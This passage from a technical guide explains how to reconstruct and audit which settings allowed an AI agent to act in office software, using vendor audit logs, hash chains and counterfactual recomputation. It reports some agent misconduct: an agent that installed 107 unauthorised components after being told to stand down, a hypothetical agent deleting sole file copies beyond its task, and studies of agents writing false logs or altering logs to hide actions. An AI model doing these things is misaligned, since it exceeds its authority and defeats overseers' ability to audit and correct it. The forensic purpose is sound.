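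If someone changes "unset" to "on" in record 31, the auditor's result no longer matches the saved `h(31)`. The forger can recalculate that hash, but then `h(32)` doesn't match, and so on to the end of the log. Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate all the later hashes too. According to *aiAuthZ* (2026), an auditor can detect this only by comparing the log with a hash stored elsewhere. The vendor could, for example, send customers the latest hash every day, and Tomas could save it.

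A hash chain also doesn't show whether the newest records are missing, because the shorter chain is still valid. Shaw tested this by crashing a database that confirmed each record before saving it to disk. In five runs the database lost seven decisions that client programs had already received, and every chain still passed verification. When the database saved each record before confirming it, it lost none in five runs.

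At level 3, the writer signs the records with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures, and only someone with the private key can forge a record that passes the check. A signature protects a record only from the time of signing, so one added after an incident doesn't prove that the record was unaltered before then.

None of these methods can detect an entry that was false when it was written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, gave the coding agent aider a hash chain and made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification all 28 times. A software fault could likewise record that Tomas had turned file actions on when he had not, and the hash chain and signature would then protect the false entry.

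Dai and colleagues' remedy was to keep a second, separately written log of the messages between the agent's software and the model, and to compare it with the original record in both directions. On one set of runs, this exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. They tested coding agents, not settings, but the same principle applies to settings. Tomas's own snapshots are a second record of the tenant's values. If the vendor's record shows "on, set by Tomas" and the snapshot from the night before shows "unset", he has grounds to challenge the vendor's record.

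### Saving the record before the agent acts

If the software writes the record after the agent acts, a crash can leave files moved with no record of why. The service that Shaw tested saves each decision before it answers the agent, and gives no answer if it can't save the decision. An agent that gets no answer either stops, or continues and leaves a note that it acted without a decision.

Shaw tested this design with 13 kinds of fault, such as a crashed database or a full disk, in 70 runs, some of them without a fault. Across 155,946 requests, every decision that a client received was in the log exactly once. But the log also contained 287 decisions that never reached the client and another 4,548 that arrived after the client's two-second deadline. An entry that reads "allowed" therefore doesn't prove that the agent acted, which is why Ruth's record needs its link to the action log.

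Stopping when the record can't be saved also means a storage fault can make the assistant unavailable. That risk is acceptable for an agent that moves shared files, but probably not for one that only suggests wording.

### Logging every decision or only the changes

A firm could save space by logging only changes to settings and working out past decisions from them when somebody asks. The estimate below assumes 400 staff who each make 25 requests a day on 250 working days a year. It also assumes 50 actions per request and 2 KB per full record, about the size of Ruth's.

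| What the firm logs | Entries per year | Storage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Full record for every action | 125 million | 250 GB |
| Full record for every request | 2.5 million | 5 GB |
| Short entry for every request, with each combination of settings saved once | 2.5 million short, 3,000 full | 756 MB |
| Changes and nightly snapshots | 2,000 changes, 365 snapshots | 185 MB |

Each short entry is 300 bytes, enough for the time, user, request, approval and links. For comparison, the smallest record in *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) has six fields and takes about 200 bytes. The last row assumes 1 KB per change and 500 KB per snapshot.

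The firm could afford to store any of these. A vendor with 30 million users making requests at the same rate would need about 375 TB a year to keep a full record for each request, so the storage saved by short entries would matter more.

To reconstruct a past decision, an investigator needs every value that applied at the time, the version of the rule, the rollout state, and the policy that had actually reached the user's machine. A bigger problem than storing all this is that the calculation shows what the software should have done, which may differ from what it did. For example, GitHub fixed a fault that had let some organisations enable features under an unconfigured enterprise policy. A calculation with the corrected rule would have given "disabled" for features that had been on.

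Short entries that refer to shared combinations of settings are the best compromise, provided the software saves the values it used. The firm should also log changes to the settings to show who made each choice. It can then recalculate a sample of decisions and compare them with the records. A mismatch would mean that an input is missing or that the software applied its rule incorrectly.

### Objections about cost and privacy

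Saving a record before every answer slows the software down. In Shaw's tests, which ran on one laptop, saving the record took about 45 per cent of the server's time per decision at low load. A single tenant could make about 58 decisions a second before delays became noticeable. The firm in the estimate makes 10,000 requests in an eight-hour day, or about one every three seconds. Even if the software made a separate decision for each of Ruth's 212 files, it would need less than four seconds at that rate. Larger tenants or slower databases could reach the limit, but speed is a weak objection for most offices.

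Privacy is a stronger objection to detailed activation records. They show when each employee used an agent and on which project, so a manager could use them to monitor staff. Nian and colleagues recognise that detailed logs can conflict with the principle of collecting as little personal data as possible, but they don't resolve the conflict.

However, an activation record can leave out most of the sensitive content. It must include the kind of action and the folder, but it can omit the text of Ruth's request and the contents of the drawings. The firm can replace names with codes and keep the list of codes elsewhere, under tighter access. Sharif recommends storing hashes of an agent's inputs and outputs. This works for long texts but poorly for names, since anyone with a staff list can hash every name on it and look for a match.

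Deleting personal data doesn't have to break a hash chain either. In *aiAuthZ*, the hashes cover a fingerprint of the sensitive content rather than the encrypted content itself, so the operator can erase the content after a set period and log the erasure, and the chain still passes verification. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the content of every event by default and lets the operator disclose events one at a time, so an investigator could see the Harbour Road request without reading everyone else's.

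When Open Policy Agent removes a field for privacy, it lists the field's location in the log entry, so a reader can tell that the field was removed rather than never there. Activation records should do the same. The firm should not remove any layer's value or the code for the person who set it, because without those fields nobody could tell from the record whether an administrator had chosen to let the agent act.

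## Collecting and joining the logs that vendors provide

Microsoft's audit log entry for a Copilot request can name the user, the agent and its version, the model and the files. Microsoft lists no field for the settings that allowed the agent to act, so the log does not contain an activation record. The entry gives details of a policy only when the policy blocked or restricted access to a file. Tomas has to combine entries from several logs to explain why an agent could act, and some of those entries may expire before he needs them.

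### What each vendor logs

Microsoft's compliance tools, called Purview, collect records from its office services, and audit logging is on by default. Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents, uses the same log. In the table, "not documented" means Microsoft's descriptions of its log entries don't cover the point. The rows for the other four vendors reflect what they documented in 2025, so a firm should check them against current pages. "Unconfirmed" marks a point to ask the vendor about.

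| Product | Administrator changes | Old and new values | User preference changes | Agent actions | Vendor's changes of default | How long entries last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 (Purview) | Yes, with gaps | For tenant-wide agent settings | Partly documented | Yes | Not documented | 180 days, or a year for some records and licences |
| Microsoft Agent 365 | Yes, in the same log | As above | Not documented | Yes, including calls to tools and other agents | Not documented | No separate period documented |
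| Google Workspace | Yes | Yes, for application settings | Unconfirmed | Use of Gemini features | Unconfirmed | Six months |
| GitHub | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Activity on GitHub's site, but not prompts in a local editor | Unconfirmed | 180 days; seven days for Git events |
| Anthropic | Yes, on the Enterprise plan | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Claude Code can export tool use | Unconfirmed | Exports last as long as the customer keeps them |
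| OpenAI | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Conversations in ChatGPT Enterprise | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Claude Code's export comes closest to recording the origin of a permission. In 2025, it recorded whether each permission decision came from the configuration or the user. The customer has to turn the export on and provide storage for it.

### Microsoft's entries for settings

Purview's most useful entries cover tenant-wide agent settings. According to Microsoft, each one gives the setting's name, its old and new values, and any users or groups that the administrator added or removed. Entries for actions on a single agent, such as blocking it, identify the agent and the people affected but have no fields for old and new values. To learn an agent's earlier state, an investigator has to find the previous entry.

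Two operations in Microsoft's list have almost the same name, `UpdatedTenantSettings` for agents and `UpdateTenantSettings` for Copilot, so entries are easy to miss. Policies in Microsoft's Cloud Policy service have separate entries, including one for a change in a policy's priority. Tomas should collect these too, since reordering two policies could change the effective setting without changing either policy's value.

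The log may also cover less than its documentation suggests. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) reports that tests early that year found entries only for agents made in Copilot Studio. Blocking a SharePoint agent or one of Microsoft's own agents left no entry, and the history of one wrongly deployed agent was impossible to trace. The log did include a tenant-wide change that disabled third-party agents.

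These tests covered one tenant, and Microsoft may have filled the gap since. Microsoft's log schema, the formal description of the log's fields, has a category for the company's own agents. Tomas can check by blocking and unblocking one test agent of each kind, then searching the log for the entries.

Microsoft says that Copilot Studio logs changes to an agent's content and settings, so the person who built an agent may appear in the log even if no administrator changed anything.

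Changes to user preferences are less certain to be logged. The schema has a record type for changes to "user or tenant settings related to Copilot", but the matching operation in Microsoft's list covers only changes made by an administrator or by the system on an administrator's behalf. Changing a switch like Ruth's for shared folders might therefore leave no entry.

Microsoft doesn't document a log entry for its own changes to default settings either. The schema has user types for Microsoft's datacentre administrators and for policies that Microsoft manages, so Microsoft could log a change when it writes a new value into a tenant. But if the tenant's setting is unset and only the default changes, no stored value changes and there may be nothing to log.

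An agent may also have played a part in a change logged under an administrator's name. Since July 2026, all Microsoft 365 administrators have been able to use an Admin agent that proposes changes and makes them once the administrator confirms. According to Microsoft's *MC1436831* (2026), these changes appear in the log of the service concerned, but the notice doesn't specify whether the entry names the agent. If the same account made a Copilot request from the admin centre a few seconds before the change, the agent was probably involved.

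### When the entries expire

Microsoft says that Copilot audit entries last 180 days by default, and that the Premium version of its audit service keeps Exchange, SharePoint, OneDrive and Entra records for a year and all others for 180 days. Topedia says that agent-management entries last up to 365 days under an E5 licence, but the admin centre that produces them isn't one of those four services. Tomas should plan for 180 days until he finds an older entry in his own log.

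A retention period of 180 days can be too short to answer a question about settings. Tomas gave the estimators access to the assistant on 13 April, so the entry would be deleted from a log with 180-day retention on 10 October, four days before Ruth made her request on 14 October. The firm would still have the entries for all 212 moved files, but not the one for the decision that gave her access.

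The firm should therefore export its records of setting changes every month and keep them longer than its records of actions. By the earlier estimate, a year of setting changes takes up only about 2 MB.

Customers can also pay to keep records in Purview for up to ten years. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) recommends keeping some types of log data for at least seven. However, *Control 1.7*, a third-party compliance guide, reports a fixed one-year limit on records generated by applications and other non-user accounts. If that limit applies to agents with their own accounts, customers would have to export those agents' records to keep them for more than a year, even if they pay for longer retention.

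Purview's log covers non-Microsoft AI apps only after the customer turns on pay-as-you-go billing. A customer that turns it on after an incident shouldn't expect to find earlier entries for those apps.

### Joining an action to a request

Tomas first exports the raw entries and saves an unaltered copy, along with the search terms he used. He should start early, because a 90-day search that Topedia ran took 3 hours and 20 minutes on one day and seven minutes on another.

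Next, Tomas converts all the times to one time zone. Microsoft gives its times in UTC, which is an hour behind British Summer Time, so if Ruth remembers approving the move at about 15:42, he should look for an entry near 14:42. Microsoft records the time when it generated the record, which may be slightly later than the action.

Timestamps for the same event can differ by seconds or minutes between systems. Tomas can measure the difference by making one harmless change that both systems record, then comparing the two timestamps. If the clock on the firm's own server is 90 seconds ahead of Microsoft's, he subtracts 90 seconds from the server's timestamps and keeps the originals in a separate column.

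He then lists every identity under which each person and agent might appear. An agent that uses Ruth's permissions may appear under her account. If an application uses its own permissions in SharePoint, the user field can show `app@sharepoint` even though a person started the task. The application's name and the event details may then help identify it.

Agent 365 gives an agent a separate identity, called an agent instance. Microsoft tells customers to audit an instance "as you would a user", and the instance's management page shows its user ID and owner. The owner may not be the person who made the request, so Tomas also needs the log entry for the conversation between that person and the agent.

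More links are needed when agents pass tasks to each other. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes each such handover as a potential accountability gap. Agent 365 covers interactions between agents, so Tomas should look for an entry at each handover and mark any that is missing. If he attributes the last agent's action directly to the first user, he may overlook an agent that changed the task along the way.

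Microsoft also labels administrators such as Tomas as regular users in the Entra log, so a search limited to administrators would miss the entry for Tomas adding Ruth to a group. He should search by account name instead.

Once the times and identities are in order, Tomas can match the request to the files. Microsoft's schema has an optional field, `CorrelationId`, for connecting a user's actions across Microsoft services. Neither of the two sample entries in Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* contains it.

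The next best link is the file's identifier. Copilot entries and SharePoint's file entries both have a field for an item's unique ID. But the SharePoint schema defines its ID as a GUID, a standard identifier format, while Microsoft's sample Copilot entry has a long string in a different format. Tomas should test the match on a file he knows before relying on it.

File paths are less reliable because the assistant renamed and moved Ruth's files, so a join on the path could treat one drawing as two. Case distinguishes identity that depends on a thing's location from identity that depends on the thing itself, and Tomas needs the second kind here. He should also avoid joining on the `Id` at the top of each entry, because it identifies the entry and not the file.

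Even correctly joined logs can miss some activity. After Microsoft logs a user opening a file, it doesn't log the same user opening it again for the next five minutes, and it applies the same rule to changes. If Ruth edits a drawing at 15:40 and the assistant edits it under her account at 15:42, the log may contain only one entry for both edits.

If no identifier matches, Tomas can still match entries by user and time, but he should mark the result as an inference. The message IDs in Microsoft's samples look like timestamps in milliseconds, but those times would be almost five months later than the dates of the entries, so he shouldn't use the IDs to put events in order.

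### Finding the settings in force at the time

An entry for a setting gives the moment of a change, whereas Tomas needs the value at the moment of an action. He can work it out with this rule, taking the first line that applies:

```
value at time t = new value in the latest change at or before t
                  otherwise, old value in the first change after t
                  otherwise, value in the snapshot nearest to t
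```

All three lines hold only if no unlogged change happened in between. When a log gives old and new values, Tomas can partly check this by comparing each entry's new value with the next entry's old value. Suppose one entry changes agent access from "all users" to "no users" in May, and the next changes it from "all users" to "specific users" in September. The value must have returned to "all users" between them, so an entry is missing. A colleague may have made a change that the log doesn't cover, or the vendor may have changed the value itself.

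New values also take time to reach users. If an administrator changed the setting on the same day as the action, Tomas should record both the old and new values as possible unless he can show which one the software used.

### The Harbour Road logs

Suppose the vendor of Ruth's assistant provides three logs, for requests, files and settings. Tomas exports them after the incident and puts the relevant entries in order.

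| Log | Time (UTC) | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | 13 April, 08:15:20 | Tomas changed assistant access from "unset" to "on" for the estimating group |
| Requests | 14 October, 14:41:12 | Ruth, request 8841, assistant version 4.2.1, with the IDs of 212 files |
| Files | 14 October, 14:42:09 to 14:45:40 | 215 files moved under Ruth's account |
| Settings | 15 October, 08:10:02 | Tomas changed file actions from "unset" to "off" |

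Joining the request to the file log by user and time attributes 215 moves to the assistant, including three that Ruth made by hand while she waited. Joining them by file ID excludes those three and gives the correct total of 212.

The last change to assistant access before Ruth's request was in April, when Tomas set it to "on". He has this entry only because the firm exports its settings log every month. The log shows no change to file actions before the request, so he uses the old value recorded in the first change after it, which is "unset". If the log is complete, the firm had made no choice about file actions when Ruth sent her request.

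The October change was Tomas's response to the incident, so the "off" on the settings page afterwards doesn't show what applied to Ruth's request.

None of the three logs contains the vendor's default for file actions, the date the feature reached the firm, or the state of Ruth's shared-folder switch. Tomas can find the default in the vendor's notice, VN-2207, but he has to ask the vendor for the other two.

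### Drawing the result as a provenance graph

A table works for one incident, but it doesn't show which entry depended on which. A provenance graph does. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published a common vocabulary for such graphs, called PROV, in 2013. PROV has three main terms:

- An entity is a thing whose history matters, such as a file, a request or the value of a setting.
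- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
- An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

PROV's "agent" is much broader than "AI agent". In the Harbour Road case, Ruth, Tomas, the vendor and the assistant are all agents in this sense.

In 2025, Souza and colleagues proposed PROV-AGENT, which extends the PROV vocabulary to AI workflows. It treats an AI agent as one kind of PROV agent, each tool use or model call as an activity, and prompts and responses as entities. An investigator can then trace a poor result back to the tool, then to the model's response, and then to the prompt. Souza and colleagues designed it for scientific workflows, so Tomas would have to add his own entities for settings.

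Each line below is one link in the graph for Ruth's request. The links point backwards, from a result to whatever it came from.

```
new-folder-layout      wasGeneratedBy     move-files
move-files             wasAssociatedWith  office-assistant
office-assistant       actedOnBehalfOf    ruth
move-files             used               request-8841
request-8841           wasAttributedTo    ruth
move-files             used               activation-decision
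activation-decision    wasGeneratedBy     resolve-settings
resolve-settings       used               assistant-access-on
assistant-access-on    wasAttributedTo    tomas
resolve-settings       used               file-actions-unset
resolve-settings       used               file-actions-default-on
file-actions-default-on  wasAttributedTo  vendor
```

From the new folder layout, Tomas can follow one path through the request to Ruth, a second through the access setting to himself, and a third through the default to the vendor. The firm's unset value has its own entity because otherwise the graph would look the same as if nobody had checked the tenant policy.

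Tomas should attach the supporting evidence to each link. The link from the move to the request has 212 matching file IDs as evidence. The links around `resolve-settings` are weaker, because no log records that step and he has inferred it from the product's documented rule. If he draws both kinds of link the same way, a reader could mistake his inference for a logged fact.

### The missing Copilot entries of 2025

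Joining logs cannot recover entries that were never recorded. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* describes how the company's chief technology officer, Zack Korman, found on 4 July 2025 that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes returned information from a file without an audit log entry showing that it had opened the file. An employee could have used the fault to read sensitive files unnoticed.

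Korman reported the problem to Microsoft, which fixed it in August. Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures* says he published the finding after Microsoft told him it would not inform customers. Customers would otherwise have had no reason to doubt their logs for the affected period.

Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an independent test of the fix, in which the audit entry listed the files Copilot had reviewed when summarising a document. Microsoft's current documentation also includes these files in its description of an entry. The known fault appears to be fixed, though one test can't rule out similar faults.

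The test doesn't show that Microsoft restored the missing entries. A file's absence from exported logs from before the fix doesn't prove that Copilot never opened it.

Tomas can look for similar gaps by comparing the audit log with the compliance record of each Copilot conversation, which Microsoft stores in the user's mailbox. Office 365 IT Pros found that this record also listed the files Copilot had consulted. A file that appears in only one of the two needs an explanation. The two records aren't fully independent, because Microsoft produces both and one fault could affect both.

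Tomas would also find the text of Ruth's request in the mailbox record, since the audit entry identifies her messages without quoting them. The mailbox record may have its own retention policy, so he should check that the firm isn't deleting conversations sooner than audit entries. However, keeping more of these records carries a legal risk. Office 365 IT Pros cites a law firm's warning that a record of Copilot opening a file could lead the other side in a lawsuit to demand that file.

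Some gaps in the logs are by design. Microsoft logs the start of each scheduled Copilot prompt, but this entry doesn't confirm that the prompt finished. According to an undated Microsoft training page, Copilot entries also don't identify the user's device, and Microsoft doesn't support auditing Copilot in Teams when transcripts are off. The page also lists administrators' changes to Copilot as missing from the log, which is no longer true, so Tomas should test the other two limits before relying on them.

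### Rollout history and what to ask the vendor

Usually, only the vendor's systems record when a feature reached a tenant. The vendor controls a staged rollout from its own servers and can pause or reverse it without changing any customer's settings, so there is no administrator action for the customer to log. A vendor may also prefer not to share its rollout history because it could reveal experiments or unreleased features.

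Public notices normally give only a range of dates for a rollout. Microsoft's *MC1169075* (2025), for example, announced that logging of agent administration would reach customers between late October and mid-November 2025. If Tomas searches for changes in the first week of that November and finds none, he can't tell from the notice whether nobody made any or logging hadn't reached his tenant yet.

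He can narrow the range to a single day by checking a test account daily. Otherwise, he can look for the first request entry with the new version of the agent. The version had arrived by that date, but it may have been there for weeks before anyone used it.

For an exact answer he has to open a support case. He should give the tenant's ID, Ruth's account, the time in UTC and the ID of the request entry, then ask for:

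- the date when file actions reached the tenant, and when they reached Ruth's account
- any dates when the vendor withdrew or restored the feature
- the default for file actions on 14 October
- the value of Ruth's shared-folder switch, and whether she had ever changed it
- the version of the precedence rule that the software applied

He should also ask the vendor to preserve the underlying records while it prepares its answer, since the vendor's logs may expire too. The vendor may have no duty to provide any of this unless the contract requires it, so it is better for the firm to negotiate access to rollout history when it buys or renews the product.

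## Reconstructing an activation after an incident

With the exported logs and the vendor's answers, Tomas can work out whether the settings allowed an agent to act. He takes six steps, each of which depends on the one before:

1. Preserve the logs and the current settings.
2. Fix the time of the action.
3. Recover the settings in force at that time.
4. Recompute the effective setting for each condition.
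5. Compare the result with what the agent did.
6. Change one layer at a time and recompute, to see which values made a difference.

Tomas should ask the vendor on the first day to preserve its logs, the exact version of the agent and the change log for that version, because some evidence lasts only a few weeks. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic kept prompts and answers for 30 days by default, and that approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. The paper recommends that companies keep complete logs for an initial period and extend that period when an incident needs investigation. If the agent is still doing damage, stopping it takes priority over preserving evidence, but a screenshot of the settings page takes only seconds.

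An investigator should not ask the agent to collect the evidence. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) warn that a compromised agent may alter logs to hide what it did. They drew on 23 experts to list what a report on an agent security incident needs.

For the second step, the most useful time is when the software checked the settings, which may be earlier than the first change to a file. The settings can change during a long task.

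In the third step, Tomas has to separate when someone saved a setting from when it took effect. Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, tested new data loss prevention (DLP) policies, which restrict what people and software may do with sensitive content. The policies took days to start working, although Microsoft's portal showed synchronisation as complete. A log entry recording a settings change the day before an incident is therefore weak evidence that the new value applied during the incident.

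The fifth step requires evidence of what the agent did as well as what it was permitted to do. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording the tools an agent could use, the tools it did use, and the identity behind each use.

### Four days in November

Suppose the building firm starts using a second agent, from a different vendor, to keep its document archive in order. On Thursday 12 November, a buyer called Owen finds that 340 delivery notes have disappeared. Of these, 312 were duplicates, but 28 were the only copies.

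The agent can delete files for Owen only if three conditions hold:

```
allowed   = access AND deletion AND clean-up

access    = on if the user is in the archive group, otherwise off
deletion  = tenant value if set, otherwise vendor default
clean-up  = user value if set, otherwise off
```

Tomas preserves the logs and puts the entries in order.

| Time (GMT) | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 November, 10:00:00 | The vendor changes its default for deletion from off to on in the firm's tenant | Vendor's reply to a support case |
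| Tuesday 10 November, 11:32:05 | Tomas adds the purchasing department, including Owen, to the archive group | Administrator log |
| Wednesday 11 November, 16:05:40 | Owen accepts a prompt that offers to clear up duplicate files automatically | Preference log |
| Thursday 12 November, 02:00:11 to 02:03:50 | The agent deletes 340 files under Owen's account | File log |
| Thursday 12 November, 09:25:30 | Tomas changes deletion from unset to off | Administrator log |

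The settings page now shows deletion as off, but the old value in Tomas's log entry from Thursday morning is "unset", so the vendor's default applied during the night.

He then computes the result for each evening that week, to see when the agent first had permission.

| Evening | Access | Deletion | Clean-up | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Off | Off | Off | No |
| Monday | Off | On | Off | No |
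| Tuesday | On | On | Off | No |
| Wednesday | On | On | On | Yes |

The answer first becomes "yes" on Wednesday, with Owen's click, which looks like the cause only because it came last. If the vendor had changed its default on Wednesday night instead of Monday, the vendor's change would have looked decisive, although the agent would have acted under the same values.

Changing one layer at a time avoids this mistake because the calculation doesn't use the order of events. Tomas starts with the values at 02:00:11 on Thursday and replaces one of them in each row.

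| Layer he changes | Value at the time | Replacement | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor default for deletion | On | Off | No |
| Owen's group membership | Member | Not a member | No |
| Owen's answer to the prompt | Accepted | No answer | No |
| Tenant value for deletion | Unset | Off | No |

Any one of the four replacements would have prevented the deletion. The last row is the easiest to miss because it concerns something Tomas didn't do, so there is no log entry for it before the incident. An investigator who reversed only the logged changes would find the other three causes but miss the firm's omission.

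Testing one layer at a time can also hide a cause. Suppose Owen already had access through another group, for people who handle contracts. Removing him from either group alone would change nothing, so both memberships would look irrelevant, even though removing him from both would have stopped the agent. When replacing one value makes no difference, Tomas should try replacing it together with others. The extra group brings the number of on/off values to five, so a script can test all 32 combinations.

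### If one log is missing

Suppose the vendor never answers the support case. Tomas's latest evidence of the default is then an October notice that lists it as off. With that value, his formula returns "not allowed". Since the agent deleted the files anyway, he would accuse the vendor of failing to enforce a setting, when its software had worked as designed under a default that had changed.

Each missing log could mislead him in a different way.

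| Missing evidence | What Tomas would still have | Mistake he could make |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's default history | A notice from October, with the default off | Thinking that the software ignored the default |
| Administrator log | A group list from 1 November without Owen, and a deletion setting that now reads "off" | Thinking that the agent broke two rules |
| Preference log | Owen's clean-up switch, now on | Assuming that he turned it on before the deletion |
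| File log | 340 missing files | Assuming that the agent deleted them |

The text-tracing method that Nian and colleagues tested cannot recover a missing setting, so it is safest to run the calculation with every value the setting could have had. If the results agree, the missing value doesn't matter. Here they differ, because the agent had permission only if the default was on. If the preference log showed that Owen had refused the prompt, however, the agent would not have had permission under either default, and Tomas would not need the vendor's answer.

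### Four possible findings

Once Tomas has compared the settings with the agent's conduct, he can reach one of four findings.

| Finding | What the evidence shows | Example from the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | The settings allowed the action, and it was part of the task | The 312 duplicates |
| Not enforced | The settings forbade the action, but the software let it happen | A deletion after a ban had taken effect |
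| Beyond the task | The settings allowed this kind of action, but the task didn't include this one | The 28 sole copies |
| Undecided | The evidence fits more than one finding | The vendor won't disclose its default |

Owen agreed to let the agent clear up duplicates, so a single finding would not fit all 340 files. The settings did not distinguish duplicates from sole copies, so Tomas can make that distinction only from the wording of the prompt.

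Investigators may feel pressure to avoid "undecided" because it names nobody. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, argues for allowing it, and contrasts this with tools designed to identify the agent or step at fault in every failure. Solozobov scored how much of the evidence needed to reconstruct a decision survived in four sets of agent records that looked alike. The scores ranged from 0.458 to 0.833 out of 1. The records came from tests and public examples, not from office software, but they show that two logs can record the same outcome and differ widely in how much of the decision investigators can reconstruct from them.

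### Confidential mail in Copilot, early 2026

A fault in Microsoft 365 shows how an enforcement failure can look to a customer. It involved Copilot Chat rather than an agent, but the same comparison of settings and behavior applies.

Customers can label an email as confidential and use a data loss prevention (DLP) policy to stop Copilot from processing anything with that label. Copilot Chat nevertheless summarised labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, though emails in other folders did not appear to be affected. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's advisory, CW1226324, which attributed the problem to a "code issue".

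| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Customers first report the fault |
| 3 February | Microsoft issues the advisory |
| 10 February | Microsoft's update describes a fix on its way to customers |
| 18 February | Microsoft says it is contacting some affected users |
| 20 February | The fix has reached most affected environments |

Accounts differ on when the fix began. The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, which draws on a log of Microsoft's alerts, says Microsoft started deploying a patch within three hours of logging the problem on 3 February. Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* dates the start to 10 February.

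When the fault began is even less certain. Microsoft marked the issue as ongoing since 21 January, but The Stack could not establish whether that was the date of a faulty update or only of the first complaints. If it was the date of the complaints, Copilot may have been failing to apply the policy for some time before that. According to TechInformed, the public copies of Microsoft's incident feed did not show when the defect arose, how many tenants it affected or how many emails Copilot processed.

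Microsoft told the press that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This is plausible, because the emails were the user's own drafts and sent messages. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact", which is true only of the stored policies, since they failed to keep Copilot away from labelled mail in those two folders, as they were meant to. It said it had since deployed a fix worldwide for enterprise customers.

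An administrator who opened the settings page in late January would have found a correct policy, and recomputing the effective setting would have given "blocked". Only comparing that result with Copilot's answers could have revealed the fault. Testing Copilot after the fix would not have revealed it either. When Microsoft 365 for IT Pros did so, Copilot replied that it had found an email but could not disclose the contents.

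An investigator would need the audit log for evidence from the period. Microsoft includes in it the sensitivity label and access status of each item that Copilot used, so a search for the confidential label could find candidate emails. By default, entries from 21 January would have expired around 20 July, so a firm that first heard of the fault in the autumn could check only if it had kept them longer.

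### When an agent goes beyond its task

To decide whether an action was part of the task, an investigator needs the request, any earlier instructions and whatever the user approved. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incident at a university laboratory in which all three mattered.

The lead researcher decided not to install a software tool, and a second agent, responsible for oversight, told the main agent to stand down. Six hours later the researcher forwarded an article about the tool for discussion. After the main agent commented on it, he wrote "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent replied that it would install the tool with his approval and started at once. Within twelve minutes it had installed 107 unauthorised components, overwritten a registry and tried to run a command as system administrator.

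The permissions blocked that last command but allowed the rest. The agent had unrestricted command-line access, and no rule covered installing software. The instruction to stand down existed only as a message, so the finding is "beyond the task". If the laboratory had made the refusal a rule for the software to enforce, the same installation would have been an enforcement failure, and the remedy would have been to repair the rule instead of writing one.

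Cuadros and Maiga based their timeline on system logs, command history, messages and configuration files. They questioned the agent afterwards, but treated its answers as a retrospective self-report, not as direct evidence of what caused its behaviour. If Tomas asks the archive agent why it deleted the 28 sole copies, he should treat its answers the same way. He should also check for damage that nobody has noticed yet. The oversight agent found one unauthorised package after 18 hours but missed the 107 components, which only a forensic review found days later.

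Finding out why an agent exceeded its task is harder than recomputing a setting, because an agent can behave differently when it repeats a task, while the formula for settings always gives the same answer. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a transcript is not enough to establish such a cause. The investigator has to restore the agent to a point in the middle of the task, change only the history it sees and let it continue.

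Such a test also needs a control. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, restored failed office tasks to an earlier step, replaced one action and let the agent finish five times. They then did the same with the original action:

`effect = success rate with the new action - success rate with the original action`

Without the second term, the new action would get credit for runs that would have succeeded anyway. Across 62 failed tasks, the best of 13 AI models proposed replacements that raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. When the researchers made a strong model change the last step instead of letting it choose which step to change, its result fell by 17.1 points, so an agent's last step before a failure is often not the best place to look for the mistake.

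Tomas could try this on a copy of the archive, if the vendor still offers the same version of the agent. Suppose the agent deletes sole copies in four out of five runs with the original prompt, and in one out of five when the prompt adds "only if another copy exists". This 60-percentage-point difference is weak evidence that the wording matters. If the wording had no effect, and five of the ten runs deleted sole copies, a split at least this favourable to the new wording would still occur about one time in ten. He would need more runs before attributing the deletions to the original wording.

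### Finding the account behind an unknown agent

Tomas knows which agent deleted the files and whose account it used, but an outsider often knows neither. Suppose a timber supplier receives hundreds of messages a day from an agent that demands quotations under invented names. The supplier can't see which account is behind the messages. The company that hosts the agent's AI model can, but it can't see the harm.

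Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to connect the two. It relies on canaries, which are distinctive signals that someone plants in material the agent will read. The supplier reports the problem to an authority, such as the police or an email provider's abuse team, and the procedure then has four steps:

1. The authority plants a canary, for instance by having the supplier reply with a unique reference code.
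2. It notes when the agent read the reply, and sends the canary and a narrow time window to each participating model company.
3. Each company searches the model inputs it logged during that window.
4. A company that finds a match can warn or suspend the account, or give the authority a ranked list of candidates for further investigation.

A code is enough when the agent's operator isn't trying to hide. In the tests, the researchers recovered every code they planted in a conversation. On web pages, some codes were lost when software summarised the page before the model read it, but every visible code the paper details survived more than 60 per cent of the time.

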